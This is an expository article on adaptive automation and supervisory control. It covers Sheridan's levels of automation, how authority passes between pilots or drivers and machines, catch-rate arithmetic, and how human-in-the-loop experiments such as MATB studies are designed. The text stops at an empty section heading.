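# Human-in-the-loop experiments on adaptive automation and on how supervisors intervene

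## Adaptive automation and the supervisor's job

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work while the system runs, in response to the situation or to the state of the person working with it. In a fixed division of work, by contrast, the designer decides once which jobs the machine will do. The idea of adaptive automation comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and most of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits.

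A fixed division of work between pilots and automation is awkward in an airliner. Lateral navigation keeps the aircraft on its route over the ground, and vertical navigation manages its climb and descent. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take back either one. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, considers what would happen if these functions could not be reassigned in flight. The designer would have to choose among four aircraft: one with no automation, one that always automates lateral navigation, one that always automates vertical navigation, and one that always automates both. None of these is practical, so the designer has to decide when the pilots or the automation should perform each function, not only which of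 them should perform it.

### From fixed lists to changing allocation

Function allocation is the division of work between people and machines. Designers traditionally gave each function to whichever did it better. The best-known guide for this comparison is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. It credited people with detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and the machines of the day with responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Some designers followed a cruder rule and automated everything the technology allowed, leaving the rest to the operator. Others automated a function only where a machine cost less than a person's wages.

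Critics complained that the Fitts list was too general and had no numbers. Inagaki adds that even if the list were accurate, a person who is better than the machine at some function on average may be worse at it when tired after long hours or short of time.

In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Raja Parasuraman traces the idea of adaptive automation to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The version that researchers took up grew out of a 1974 University of Illinois project, sponsored by the US Air Force, that applied artificial intelligence to cockpit automation. William Rouse, who worked on the project, later recalled that the team at first cared about getting the technology to work, not about how pilots would deal with it. Then the team ran into situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course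 of action, but the two conflicted. The team needed a way to divide tasks between them, and Fitts-style lists comparing humans with machines did not help. Rouse described the solution as the very simple insight that either the human or the computer could do many of these tasks acceptably, so there was no reason to assign them permanently to one or the other. Once the team accepted that the allocation could change, letting the kind of help change too was a small step.

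The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency applied the idea in the Pilot's Associate programme, which mostly showed how much of the necessary technology was still missing. Experiments were also lacking. Parasuraman credits a US Navy programme on function allocation in cockpits with funding the first body of studies that could test whether changing the allocation helped.

### The supervisor's five roles

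A person who hands a function to a machine takes on the new job of watching over it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues named this job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with an office. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop by itself by reading its sensors, acting, reading the sensors again and correcting. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information.

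The simplest example in their report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. In the most elaborate systems, one computer communicates with the supervisor and several others below it each run part of the process, so one person may oversee many control loops at once.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five roles. The supervisor first plans what the computer should do and when it should stop, then teaches it the plan (the 1984 report says "instructs"), for instance by programming a route. Next, the supervisor monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments to its settings while it continues. When that is not enough, the supervisor intervenes to stop a task, start a different one or take over by hand. Finally, the supervisor learns from what happened in order to plan better next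 time. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes the plans only over the longest interval.

Dividing the supervisor's job into five functions is a convenience. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists six, with diagnosing placed between monitoring and intervening. The addition matters for studying interventions because, without a diagnosis, a supervisor can notice a problem, act promptly and still do the wrong thing.

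Sometimes the automation intervenes instead of the person. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account of a nuclear power plant, extreme abnormalities trigger the emergency safeguards electronically. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

Unlike steering or turning valves, supervising comes in bursts, relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination, and involves a process too complex for one person to follow in full. Supervisors therefore have to decide how closely to watch, and Sheridan and Hennessy argue that they base this decision on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. A supervisor who distrusts a sound system will spend time checking its low-level functions and may end up preferring to do the job by hand. One who trusts an unsound system will check it too little and may leave it in control when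 they should take over. A person who has handed over most of a task can also lose track of what the machine is doing.

### How much the machine may do alone

Supervisory control ranges from elevator doors to power stations, so researchers needed a way to describe how much authority a machine has. They still use a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table paraphrases Sheridan's later, simpler wording.

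| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Deciding whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | Vetoing within that time |
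| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, then reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it selects to | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

The line that matters most runs between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 nothing happens without the person's approval, and Inagaki treats this as the last level at which the human keeps final authority. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a mode on each side of the line. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode in which the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. On the scale the two modes are neighbours. But an operator who is distracted, or who cannot make up their mind, prevents a launch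 in the semi-automatic mode and permits one in the automatic mode. Above level 6 the veto disappears too, and the person finds out afterwards or not at all. (A later proposal squeezes in a level 6.5, at which the computer announces its action as it carries it out.)

A single number for a whole machine hides a good deal, since a machine can be very active in collecting information and have no power to act on it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They split the work into four stages and let the designer pick a level for each:

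- Information acquisition is the gathering and filtering of data. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, some airliners hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has reached a certain height, for example 400 feet, so as not to distract the pilots at the worst moment.
- Information analysis turns data into something more useful, such as a prediction. A laptop that estimates its remaining battery life does this.
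- Decision selection picks a course of action. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb, and they are supposed to start climbing within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice when they are sure that it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4.
- Action implementation is the doing. A photocopier can sort and staple, sort only, or leave both to the user.

A committee of the US National Research Council applied this approach to civil air traffic control. After much debate, it concluded that information acquisition and analysis could and should be highly automated, and that human controllers should keep making the decisions, with some computer aids. Researchers also combine the two dimensions into a degree of automation, which rises when the machine has more authority and when automation extends to later stages, so a system that chooses and acts ranks above one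 that only gathers and displays information.

### Sharing, trading and the right to make the change

The levels describe how work is divided at one moment. To describe how that division changes, researchers distinguish sharing control from trading it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes the 1978 report's definition, under which a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time and trade control when they work on it at different times. A steering wheel that nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane shares control of the steering. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, trades control of speed, because either the driver or the system has it.

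Researchers use "sharing" and "trading" inconsistently. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists call any arrangement "shared control" if the automation is imperfect and the person matters, though in many of these cases the two are trading control while the person monitors the automation. Some of the confusion comes from differing views of what counts as one task. Inagaki says that a driver who steers while the computer manages the speed is sharing control, since the two have divided the driving between them. De Winter and colleagues treat speed as a separate task, so under their definition the same driver is steering manually and trading control of the speed. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who compares experiments has to check which one the experimenters used.

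According to Inagaki, adaptive allocation needs a criterion related to performance, safety or workload. Workload here means the mental demand of a task relative to the person's capacity. A mid-flight transfer of control without such a criterion is dynamic but not adaptive. In Inagaki's example, a crew has prepared an automatic landing when the air traffic controller, because of a strong wind, sends them to the opposite runway, which has no equipment for one. They must switch off the autopilot and fly by hand over mountains, short of time, so they take over control when they are least able to handle extra work. An adaptive rule might instead return a function to the pilot if the pilot's estimated workload falls below a set value. The workload estimate is the trigger for the change, and the set value is its invoking threshold.

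A person or a machine must also have the right to apply the rule. Many researchers call a system "adaptive" only when the machine makes the change, and "adaptable" when the person does. Inagaki and many older papers use "adaptive" for both. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) distinguishes the level of automation from allocation authority, the right to decide who does what. Allocation authority over changes made during operation is called invocation authority.

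Invocation authority and the level of automation both concern who is in charge, but whoever holds the authority can use it to give the other more control. A pilot who engages the autopilot holds the invocation authority and uses it to give the machine a great deal of freedom. A car that returns the steering to a driver whose attention has wandered holds the invocation authority itself and uses it to reduce its own role. The change itself can also have a level on the ten-point scale. In one scheme that Inagaki describes, the computer prepares the change and waits for the person's approval, which is level 5. In another, it makes the change without asking, which is level 7 or higher.

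### The trouble with levels

The ten levels have attracted a lot of criticism, some of it from their inventor, Sheridan. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. He also quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Shneiderman himself objects that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more automation must mean less human control. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than bare hands would. Shneiderman therefore puts human control and automation on two separate axes and asks designers to aim high on both.

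Other objections are more practical. David Kaber, a human-factors engineer, argued in a journal debate that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the debate. Cummings, speaking as a teacher at a meeting that the National Academies recorded, complained that literal-minded engineering students who are told a level five exists will set out to design to it.

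Shneiderman is right about whole systems, but his point has less force when the scale is applied to a single action. The machine either needs a person's approval for that action or it does not, and adding a second axis does not remove that choice. Levels also let experimenters state what differed between two conditions. Inagaki and two colleagues used a computer simulation to compare levels 5, 6 and 7 in an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, and level 7 gave the best result for the operator's mental workload. Such a result would be hard to report without something like the scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the framework against Kaber by arguing that researchers can simplify or elaborate it to meet some of Kaber's concerns. Even a critical paper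 lends Wickens some support. *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task* finds the traditional levels hard to apply to supervisory work, and responds by building another taxonomy.

### Two meanings of "in the loop"

The operators in the steam-generator study were software models, which have only the failings their programmers thought of. In a human-in-the-loop experiment, people run or supervise a real or simulated system so that researchers can observe what they do.

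The phrase has another common meaning in debates about weapons and artificial intelligence, where a system with a "human in the loop" cannot act until a person approves each action, as at level 5. A human-in-the-loop experiment can test such a system or one that acts without approval. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment of the second sort, in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles through high-level planning, with no manual control. With 16 missiles, the operators' performance and situation awareness fell significantly.

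## Why more machine authority needs more testing with people

A designer who lets a machine act without approval relies on the supervisor to respond sensibly when the machine is wrong. Engineers have tried to calculate how much authority a machine should have, and some of their results favour the machine over the person. But these calculations depend on an estimate of how people will behave, which becomes harder to make as the machine's authority grows. The problem is easiest to see in a decision that airline pilots must make within a second or two.

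### The rejected takeoff

Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilot must either continue the takeoff ("Go") or brake and stay on the ground ("No Go"). Under the standard rule, the pilot stops if the aircraft is below the takeoff decision speed, called V1, and otherwise takes off and then makes an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and whether the aircraft can lift off safely with one engine dead, among other things.

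The rule is hard to apply because, as Inagaki notes, pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognize the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles of all the engines. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1* (van Es, 2010) reports that rejections above V1 are rare but can end in serious accidents. Such rejections still happened years after a 1993 training package that aimed to prevent these accidents.

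Inagaki developed a probability model of the problem in several papers from 1997 to 2000. The model includes a sensor that sometimes gives a false alert and a pilot who may misread the situation, since a blown tyre, a bird strike or an engine fire can look much like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both cause harm, and the amount depends on the circumstances.

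After an alert, the model compares the expected loss from letting the pilot decide with that from letting the computer decide. (Expected loss is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability.) Inagaki proved that neither should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, while the computer should have it just below V1 if there is any chance that the pilot will hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

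A toy version of the calculation, much simpler than Inagaki's, produces the same pattern. Suppose the computer aborts the takeoff at once whenever an alert goes off below V1. Let q be the probability that an alert is genuine, and let R be the cost of aborting for no reason. Counting costs relative to a prompt and correct decision, the computer loses (1 − q) × R per alert on average. The pilot recognizes a fraction d of the false alerts and so avoids some needless aborts, but hesitates with probability h, and a late decision costs D. The pilot's average loss is therefore

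(1 − q) × (1 − d) × R + h × D

and the computer does better whenever

h × D > (1 − q) × d × R.

Early in the run there is plenty of runway left, so D is close to zero and the pilot should decide. Near V1 a moment's hesitation carries the aircraft past the speed at which it can safely stop, so D is very large and the computer should decide unless h is zero. Finding the speed at which authority should pass requires actual numbers. Suppose that a tenth of alerts are false, that pilots recognize half of the false ones, and that they hesitate 5% of the time (all invented figures). The computer should then take over as soon as a late decision does more harm than a needless abort. If pilots hesitate 10% of the time, it should take over earlier, when a late decision does half as much harm as a needless abort. The right speed therefore depends on h, which can't be measured by working on the engine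 or the software.

Inagaki also proved that the cockpit display has to change if pilots are to keep authority throughout the run. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is least time. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. In the paper that sets out the full model, Inagaki concludes that conventional warnings are not effective at reducing these accidents. In later experiments, however, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did.

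### Who should start the transfer

The takeoff result conflicts with a principle that many designers hold, usually called human-centred automation, that the person must always have the final authority. Inagaki (1995) had already challenged this principle on more general grounds in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*. After analysing large, complex systems whose operators might distrust a warning or misunderstand the situation, Inagaki concluded that it was unwise to insist on human control in every case.

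The principle can also be hard on the operator. In a Japanese article, *「人間中心の自動化」は何を目指す？*, Inagaki (稲垣, 1998) points out that operators are given command only if they also accept final responsibility, even for emergencies that no operator could have handled. He complains that under this principle people get sweets in normal times and the whip in an emergency.

In 1988, William Rouse gave another reason for letting the machine start the change. Inagaki quotes him as saying that the people who most need an aid will probably have "few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Anyone with enough spare attention to instruct the aid and check its work could probably do the task with little or no help. Rouse concluded that the aid may sometimes have to step in by itself.

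Supervisors can be too busy to ask for help, which is a good argument for giving the machine invocation authority. But a supervisor that busy is probably also too busy to check whether the help is right, so the person's veto may not be a reliable safeguard. Computers can fail too, and Inagaki points out that an operator who cannot rule out a failure has to monitor the computer's decisions about when to take over, on top of the original work.

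In what researchers call machine-initiated trading of authority, a machine takes over a function based on its own assessment of the situation, without waiting for a command. Some combat aircraft have such a system to keep them from hitting the ground. It first gives a "pull up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre.

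Airliners have ground-proximity warnings without the automatic escape, and Inagaki uses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, to argue that they might sometimes need more. When the warning sounded, the pilots immediately applied maximum thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. It is hard to think of a situation in which a pilot would want maximum thrust and extended speed brakes at once. An automatic system that retracted the brakes could have saved the aircraft, and it would have done what the pilots were plainly trying to do.

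### Warning a driver or acting for the driver

Inagaki and Sheridan later worked out the case for machine-initiated trading in cars. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a computer that watches both the traffic and the driver, and can detect two kinds of error:

- In case α, the driver fails to take a necessary action. The car ahead slows sharply, and the driver does not brake.
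- In case β, the driver takes an action that does not fit the situation. The driver starts to change lanes while a faster car is coming up from behind in the next lane.

In either case the computer can warn the driver or it can act, by braking in case α or by resisting the lane change in case β. In the formulas for comparing these options, U is an unsafe traffic situation and S is a safe one, while A is a driver who is acting and NA is one who is not. Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation correctly, and P("U"|S) is the probability of a false alarm in a safe one.

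Suppose that the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking. The computer has to get both facts right before it can help. If it then gives a warning, the driver also has to initiate an action, IA, in response. The probabilities of preventing an accident are:

- with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)
- with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because the two expressions differ only by the last factor, the probability that the driver responds properly, which cannot exceed 1. Sensor quality affects both equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. If drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings, warnings prevent 70% as many accidents as automatic braking, however good the sensors are.

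For the lane change, the computer first has to detect what the driver is about to do, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Only then does it check the traffic. It can resist in two ways. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Soft protection makes the wheel stiffer, so a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. If BO stands for a driver who breaks off the manoeuvre, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

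- with a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- with soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- with hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection performs best, and again the human factor is the only difference. But soft protection has its own human factor, P(BO|soft protection), and there is no reason to expect it to equal P(BO|warning). A stiff steering wheel and a buzzer are different experiences, so a designer who replaces one with the other has to measure the driver's response again.

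Braking for the driver is not automatically better than giving a warning, because the computer can help by mistake. In case α, the computer helps in a safe situation with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether it warns or brakes. A needless warning annoys drivers and makes them trust the system less, while needless braking may get the car hit from behind. When the situation is unsafe but the driver is already braking, the computer gives redundant help with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). That should seldom happen, since a car can easily tell whether its driver is pressing the brake.

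In case β, the probability of wrongly opposing a safe lane change is P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). A warning hinders the driver least, the driver can overpower soft protection, and hard protection prevents the lane change. The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver intends to change lanes. It then gives needless help with probability P("A"|NA) × P("U"|S) in safe traffic, or P("A"|NA) × P("U"|U) when a car is approaching. The driver would hear a needless warning, but might never notice resistance in a wheel they were not turning.

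The terms can affect one another. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in reading the traffic and errors in reading the driver are statistically independent, which would not hold if one fault, such as a failing power supply, upset both sets of sensors. They also point out that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting longer before it classifies a situation, but the driver would then have less time to respond to a warning. Improving P("U"|S) can therefore make P(IA|warning) worse. If false alarms teach drivers to ignore the system, P(IA|warning) also depends on the sensors' past accuracy, so it will change as engineers improve the rest of the system.

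Inagaki and two colleagues tested warnings and automatic action in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no mistakes. When drivers disregarded the warnings, the warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action did. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, which they could not override, even though it was the safest option. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are less willing to let it stop them from doing what they want. Soft protection, which drivers can override, might be a compromise, but its effect again depends on how drivers respond, and that has to be measured.

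### Simulated operators and drivers

Computer simulations can handle longer tasks than these formulas. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated a leaking steam generator, for which the emergency procedure has seven steps, each with several substeps. Stopping the coolant flow through a pipe, for instance, requires sending a command to close a valve, operating the valve and checking its state. The researchers drew the work as a network of tasks, assigned each task to the operator or the automation, and built versions for levels 5 (approval first), 6 (limited time for a veto) and 7 (report afterwards).

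They ran the network many times as a discrete-event simulation, in which the program steps from one event to the next. The runs included random variation and used different assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were. The software also estimated the operator's workload from moment to moment, using a theory that tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resources. For example, two verbal tasks interfere with each other more than a verbal task and a spatial one.

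Level 6 was the fastest and level 7 gave the least workload, but "least workload" needs a definition, since one can measure workload by its peak, average, total over the operation or time above some limit. A simulation like this can easily show that speed and workload favour different levels, but it cannot measure how reliable the operators are, because the researchers have to supply that as an input.

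Another group used the same software to study whether three people with more automation could run the bridge of a US Navy destroyer, which normally needed nine. They could compare workload under several divisions of labour in simulation, without taking six people off a real bridge. This is useful only if the simulated sailors get overloaded in the same circumstances as real ones.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a more recent method that is meant to provide a mathematical guarantee. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) The method starts with a simulated driver following another car. The driver is a program built on ACT-R, a psychological model of perception, memory and decision-making that works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. It chooses an acceleration based on the time headway, the gap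 to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed.

This program is too complicated to analyse exhaustively, so the researchers reduce it to a simpler machine. A learning algorithm feeds the simulated driver sequences of headways, records the responses, and constructs a machine that would respond in the same way. It then tries random sequences on both and corrects the simpler machine whenever the two disagree. With four possible headway values, the resulting machine has 13 states and 52 transitions.

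The automation has three modes. In nominal mode, it accepts the driver's chosen acceleration. In advisory mode, it gives a hint, and the simulated driver checks the headway again before deciding. In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes. The choice of mode depends on the headway and the time to collision, with example safety limits of 1.5 and 2 seconds.

The researchers treat the system as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver, the car in front and sensor errors. A program searches for a strategy that prevents a collision in every sequence of events the model allows, whereas a set of test runs covers only some of them. In their example, the program found such a strategy.

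But the model includes only the driving behaviour that the learning algorithm found in another program. Hajnorouzi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds if people behave as the model describes. They propose testing each strategy against the full simulated driver and refining the small model when the strategy fails, though they had not yet done this refinement in their example. They add that experiments with real people will ultimately be necessary. For example, the simulated driver reconsiders when it gets a hint, and real drivers may not.

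### What changes when authority rises

All of these methods depend on the probability that a person will do the right thing in time. When a machine can act without approval, this is the catch rate, the probability that the supervisor notices an error, works out what is wrong and corrects it before it does harm. There are good reasons to think that the catch rate is not a fixed property of a trained supervisor, so a rate measured in an existing system may not be a reliable basis for designing a more autonomous one.

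The most obvious reason is that the supervisor's job changes as the machine gains authority. At level 5 the supervisor checks a proposal before anything has happened, while at level 7 they read a report afterwards and have to notice any wrong action and find a way to undo it, if it can be undone. Someone who is good at checking proposals may be bad at catching and reversing mistakes.

Supervisors also get less practice as they do less. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace professor, describes people who must detect subtle problems and then take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. "Human operators are poor monitors," she says in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. She adds that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they reach their limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for something to go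 wrong.

The habits of supervision can interfere with an emergency response. In his Japanese article, Inagaki observes that pilots spend most of a flight thinking carefully about what the automation is doing, as a supervisor should. When the ground-proximity warning sounds, however, they are supposed to climb at maximum thrust without any analysis. He thinks it natural that the habit people use all the time sometimes displaces the one they hardly ever use.

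Trust changes too. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, separates overtrust, the mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, the decision to depend on it because of that belief. Someone who uses adaptive cruise control every day has many chances to see it work, and may then fail to step in because they expect it to handle a situation that only resembles earlier ones.

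The catch rate does not necessarily fall when authority rises. At level 5, people who approve hundreds of correct proposals may start approving everything, which would make that level less safe than it looks. At level 7, a supervisor with less to do might have more attention for checking. Because theory does not always predict whether the catch rate will rise or fall, a rate measured at one level is weak evidence about the rate at the next. The Boeing 737 MAX became the best-known example of a design that relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond.

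An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a wrong assumption about the supervisor could matter. A machine makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and each uncaught error causes one loss. At level 5, where the supervisor approves decisions before the machine acts, the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so 1 loss remains. At level 7, where the machine acts first and informs the supervisor afterwards, the supervisor catches 50%, so losses rise to 5 even though the machine makes no more errors than before.

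In general, if a machine makes N decisions with an error rate e, and the supervisor's catch rate is c, then

expected losses = N × e × (1 − c).

For the higher level to do no worse than the lower one, the machine's error rate must fall by the same factor that (1 − c) rises. In the example, (1 − c) rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, so the machine's errors must fall from 10 to 2 in 1,000 decisions. The table gives the result for other catch rates, with the same machine and single loss at level 5.

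| Catch rate at level 7 | Losses with 10 errors | Errors allowed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 0% | 10 | 1 |

A designer who assumed the 90% from level 5 also held at higher levels would be using the top row and would see no need to improve the machine. If the true figure were the one in the third row, that designer would expect 1 loss and get 5.

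The break-even point may also shift as the machine improves. If engineers reduce the errors from 10 to 2, supervisors see errors much less often, and those that remain may be the subtle ones. If the catch rate then drops from 50% to 20%, the 2 errors would cause 1.6 losses, and the machine would still be worse than the old arrangement. A catch rate measured with a poor prototype is therefore not enough to justify putting a better machine into service.

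The example leaves out the advantages of giving the machine more authority. Approval takes time, and supervisors sometimes reject correct decisions. If they rejected 1% of the 990 correct decisions, there would be about 10 needless rejections, which in some jobs might do more damage than the errors. Near V1, the delay alone justifies giving the computer control. Depending on the machine, the calculation can support either staying at level 5 or granting more authority, but it requires a catch rate for the level the designer proposes to use.

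In this example, a ten-point mistake about the catch rate causes one extra loss per 1,000 decisions at every level of authority. Higher authority still calls for more testing because the mistake is likely to be bigger. Most of what designers know about their operators comes from systems in which the operators did more of the work, and each increase in machine authority takes designers further from that experience. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024), who analyse the risks of supervising automated driving, likewise expect that studying how people perform when automation fails may become more important as people and machines interact more.

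### When there is no time to intervene

One might object that testing with people matters more only at intermediate levels of machine authority. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or has so much authority that nobody is allowed to, the catch rate is zero by design. On this view, there is nothing to measure, and engineers should spend their time making the machine reliable.

This is correct for the catch rate, since the formula reduces to N × e. Inagaki and Sheridan's formula for automatic braking likewise no longer includes the human response to a warning. Inagaki gives emergency braking as a real example. The event lasts a few seconds, and he considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to monitor the system, judge its performance, decide to intervene and do so in that time. An experiment in which drivers had to correct the system halfway through would mostly confirm that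 they cannot.

However, people still influence what happens before the brakes come on. Japanese authorities feared that drivers with automatic emergency braking would stop paying attention to traffic, so the systems of the time were designed to make collisions less severe rather than to avoid them. If the fear was justified, the braking system would face more emergencies than its designers had planned for, and N would rise even though the catch rate stayed at zero. If the fear was unjustified, the restriction reduced drivers' protection without any benefit.

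Inagaki argues that it was probably unjustified. Ordinary drivers rarely see emergency braking work, so they have little chance to learn to trust it. It also acts too briefly to free them for anything else, unlike cruise control, which lets them stretch their legs or look for the right road. He doubts that drivers would risk their lives by depending on a system they could not correct. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and checking it requires watching people drive with and without the system.

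A designer should also make sure that intervention really is impossible. If the controls still work, people may use them whether or not the design allows for it, and they may make things worse when they cannot usefully correct the machine. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to continue the descent by hand without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated the pilot's force on the controls as a disturbance and opposed it.

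For truly closed actions, such as an electronic safeguard that operates before anyone can react, the objection mostly holds, and most of the effort should go into testing the machine. Experiments with people then examine whether they use the system as intended, how they behave around it, and whether they can take over sensibly once it has finished.

### Models and service records as substitutes

Another objection is that designers need to know the catch rate but don't need experiments to find it. Testing people is expensive, and their performance varies. A good model can run thousands of cases overnight, and a system already in service produces data from operators doing their actual jobs.

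Models are useful for deciding what to test. Sometimes they show that an uncertain human factor hardly matters, because one design is best for every plausible value of that factor. Inagaki's conclusion about the last moments before V1 comes close to this, since it assumes only that the pilot might hesitate. But a model can also omit a factor that nobody knew about, and running the model more often will not reveal it.

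In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (2023), Rowan, a US Army officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, modeled people's workload in a simulation where they did several tasks at once. He then checked the models in three experiments with 40 people each. Some extra workload remained after a task switched between manual and automatic control, and Rowan concluded that models and system designs need to account for it.

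The finding matters because adaptive automation is usually meant to keep workload at a good level. A model that adds up only the tasks in hand leaves out the workload added by each switch, and may therefore recommend too many switches. Rowan used the experiments to find out what the models should contain, which seems the right role for experiments.

Service records have a different weakness. They come from the authority level at which the system already operates, so they are most informative about changes that don't alter the supervisor's job. An airline that replaces a sensor with a slightly better one can still use its old records to predict fairly well how pilots will respond. The records are less useful if the airline moves a decision from level 5 to level 7, because pilots will no longer be doing the job the records cover.

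One could introduce the new level and collect new records, but the public would then be part of the experiment. In the illustrative system above, it would take about 20 errors to tell a catch rate of 50% from one of 90%, and if the true rate was 50%, about 10 of those errors would cause losses. A simulator can produce 20 errors in an afternoon without hurting anyone, although working out how many people and failures a sound test needs is harder than this arithmetic suggests. Records can also understate the catch rate, because a supervisor who quietly corrects an error may leave no record of it.

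Once a tested system is in service, data from its use become much more valuable, because people in a simulator know they are in no danger. If supervisors catch fewer errors at work than they did in the experiment, the organization running the system can reduce the machine's authority again. To notice the drop, it needs to know how many errors supervisors caught in the experiment, before the system went into service.

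## How an experiment with people in the loop is designed

Many laboratory experiments on adaptive automation give a person several simple jobs at once and let a computer take over some of them. A common tool is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, a desktop simulation that two NASA researchers released in 1992. It resembles a cockpit only loosely, so people who cannot fly can learn it quickly. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe its four tasks:

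- In system monitoring, the person watches lights or dials and presses a button when one leaves its normal state.
- In tracking, the person uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square.
- In communications, the person listens for instructions and sets a radio to the frequency they give.
- In resource management, the person switches pumps on and off to keep two draining fuel tanks near a target level, while some of the pumps fail.

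Giving participants several tasks matters because supervisors usually have other things to do besides monitoring. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who only monitored the automation caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. They did much worse when they also had to do tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand.

### One experiment from start to finish

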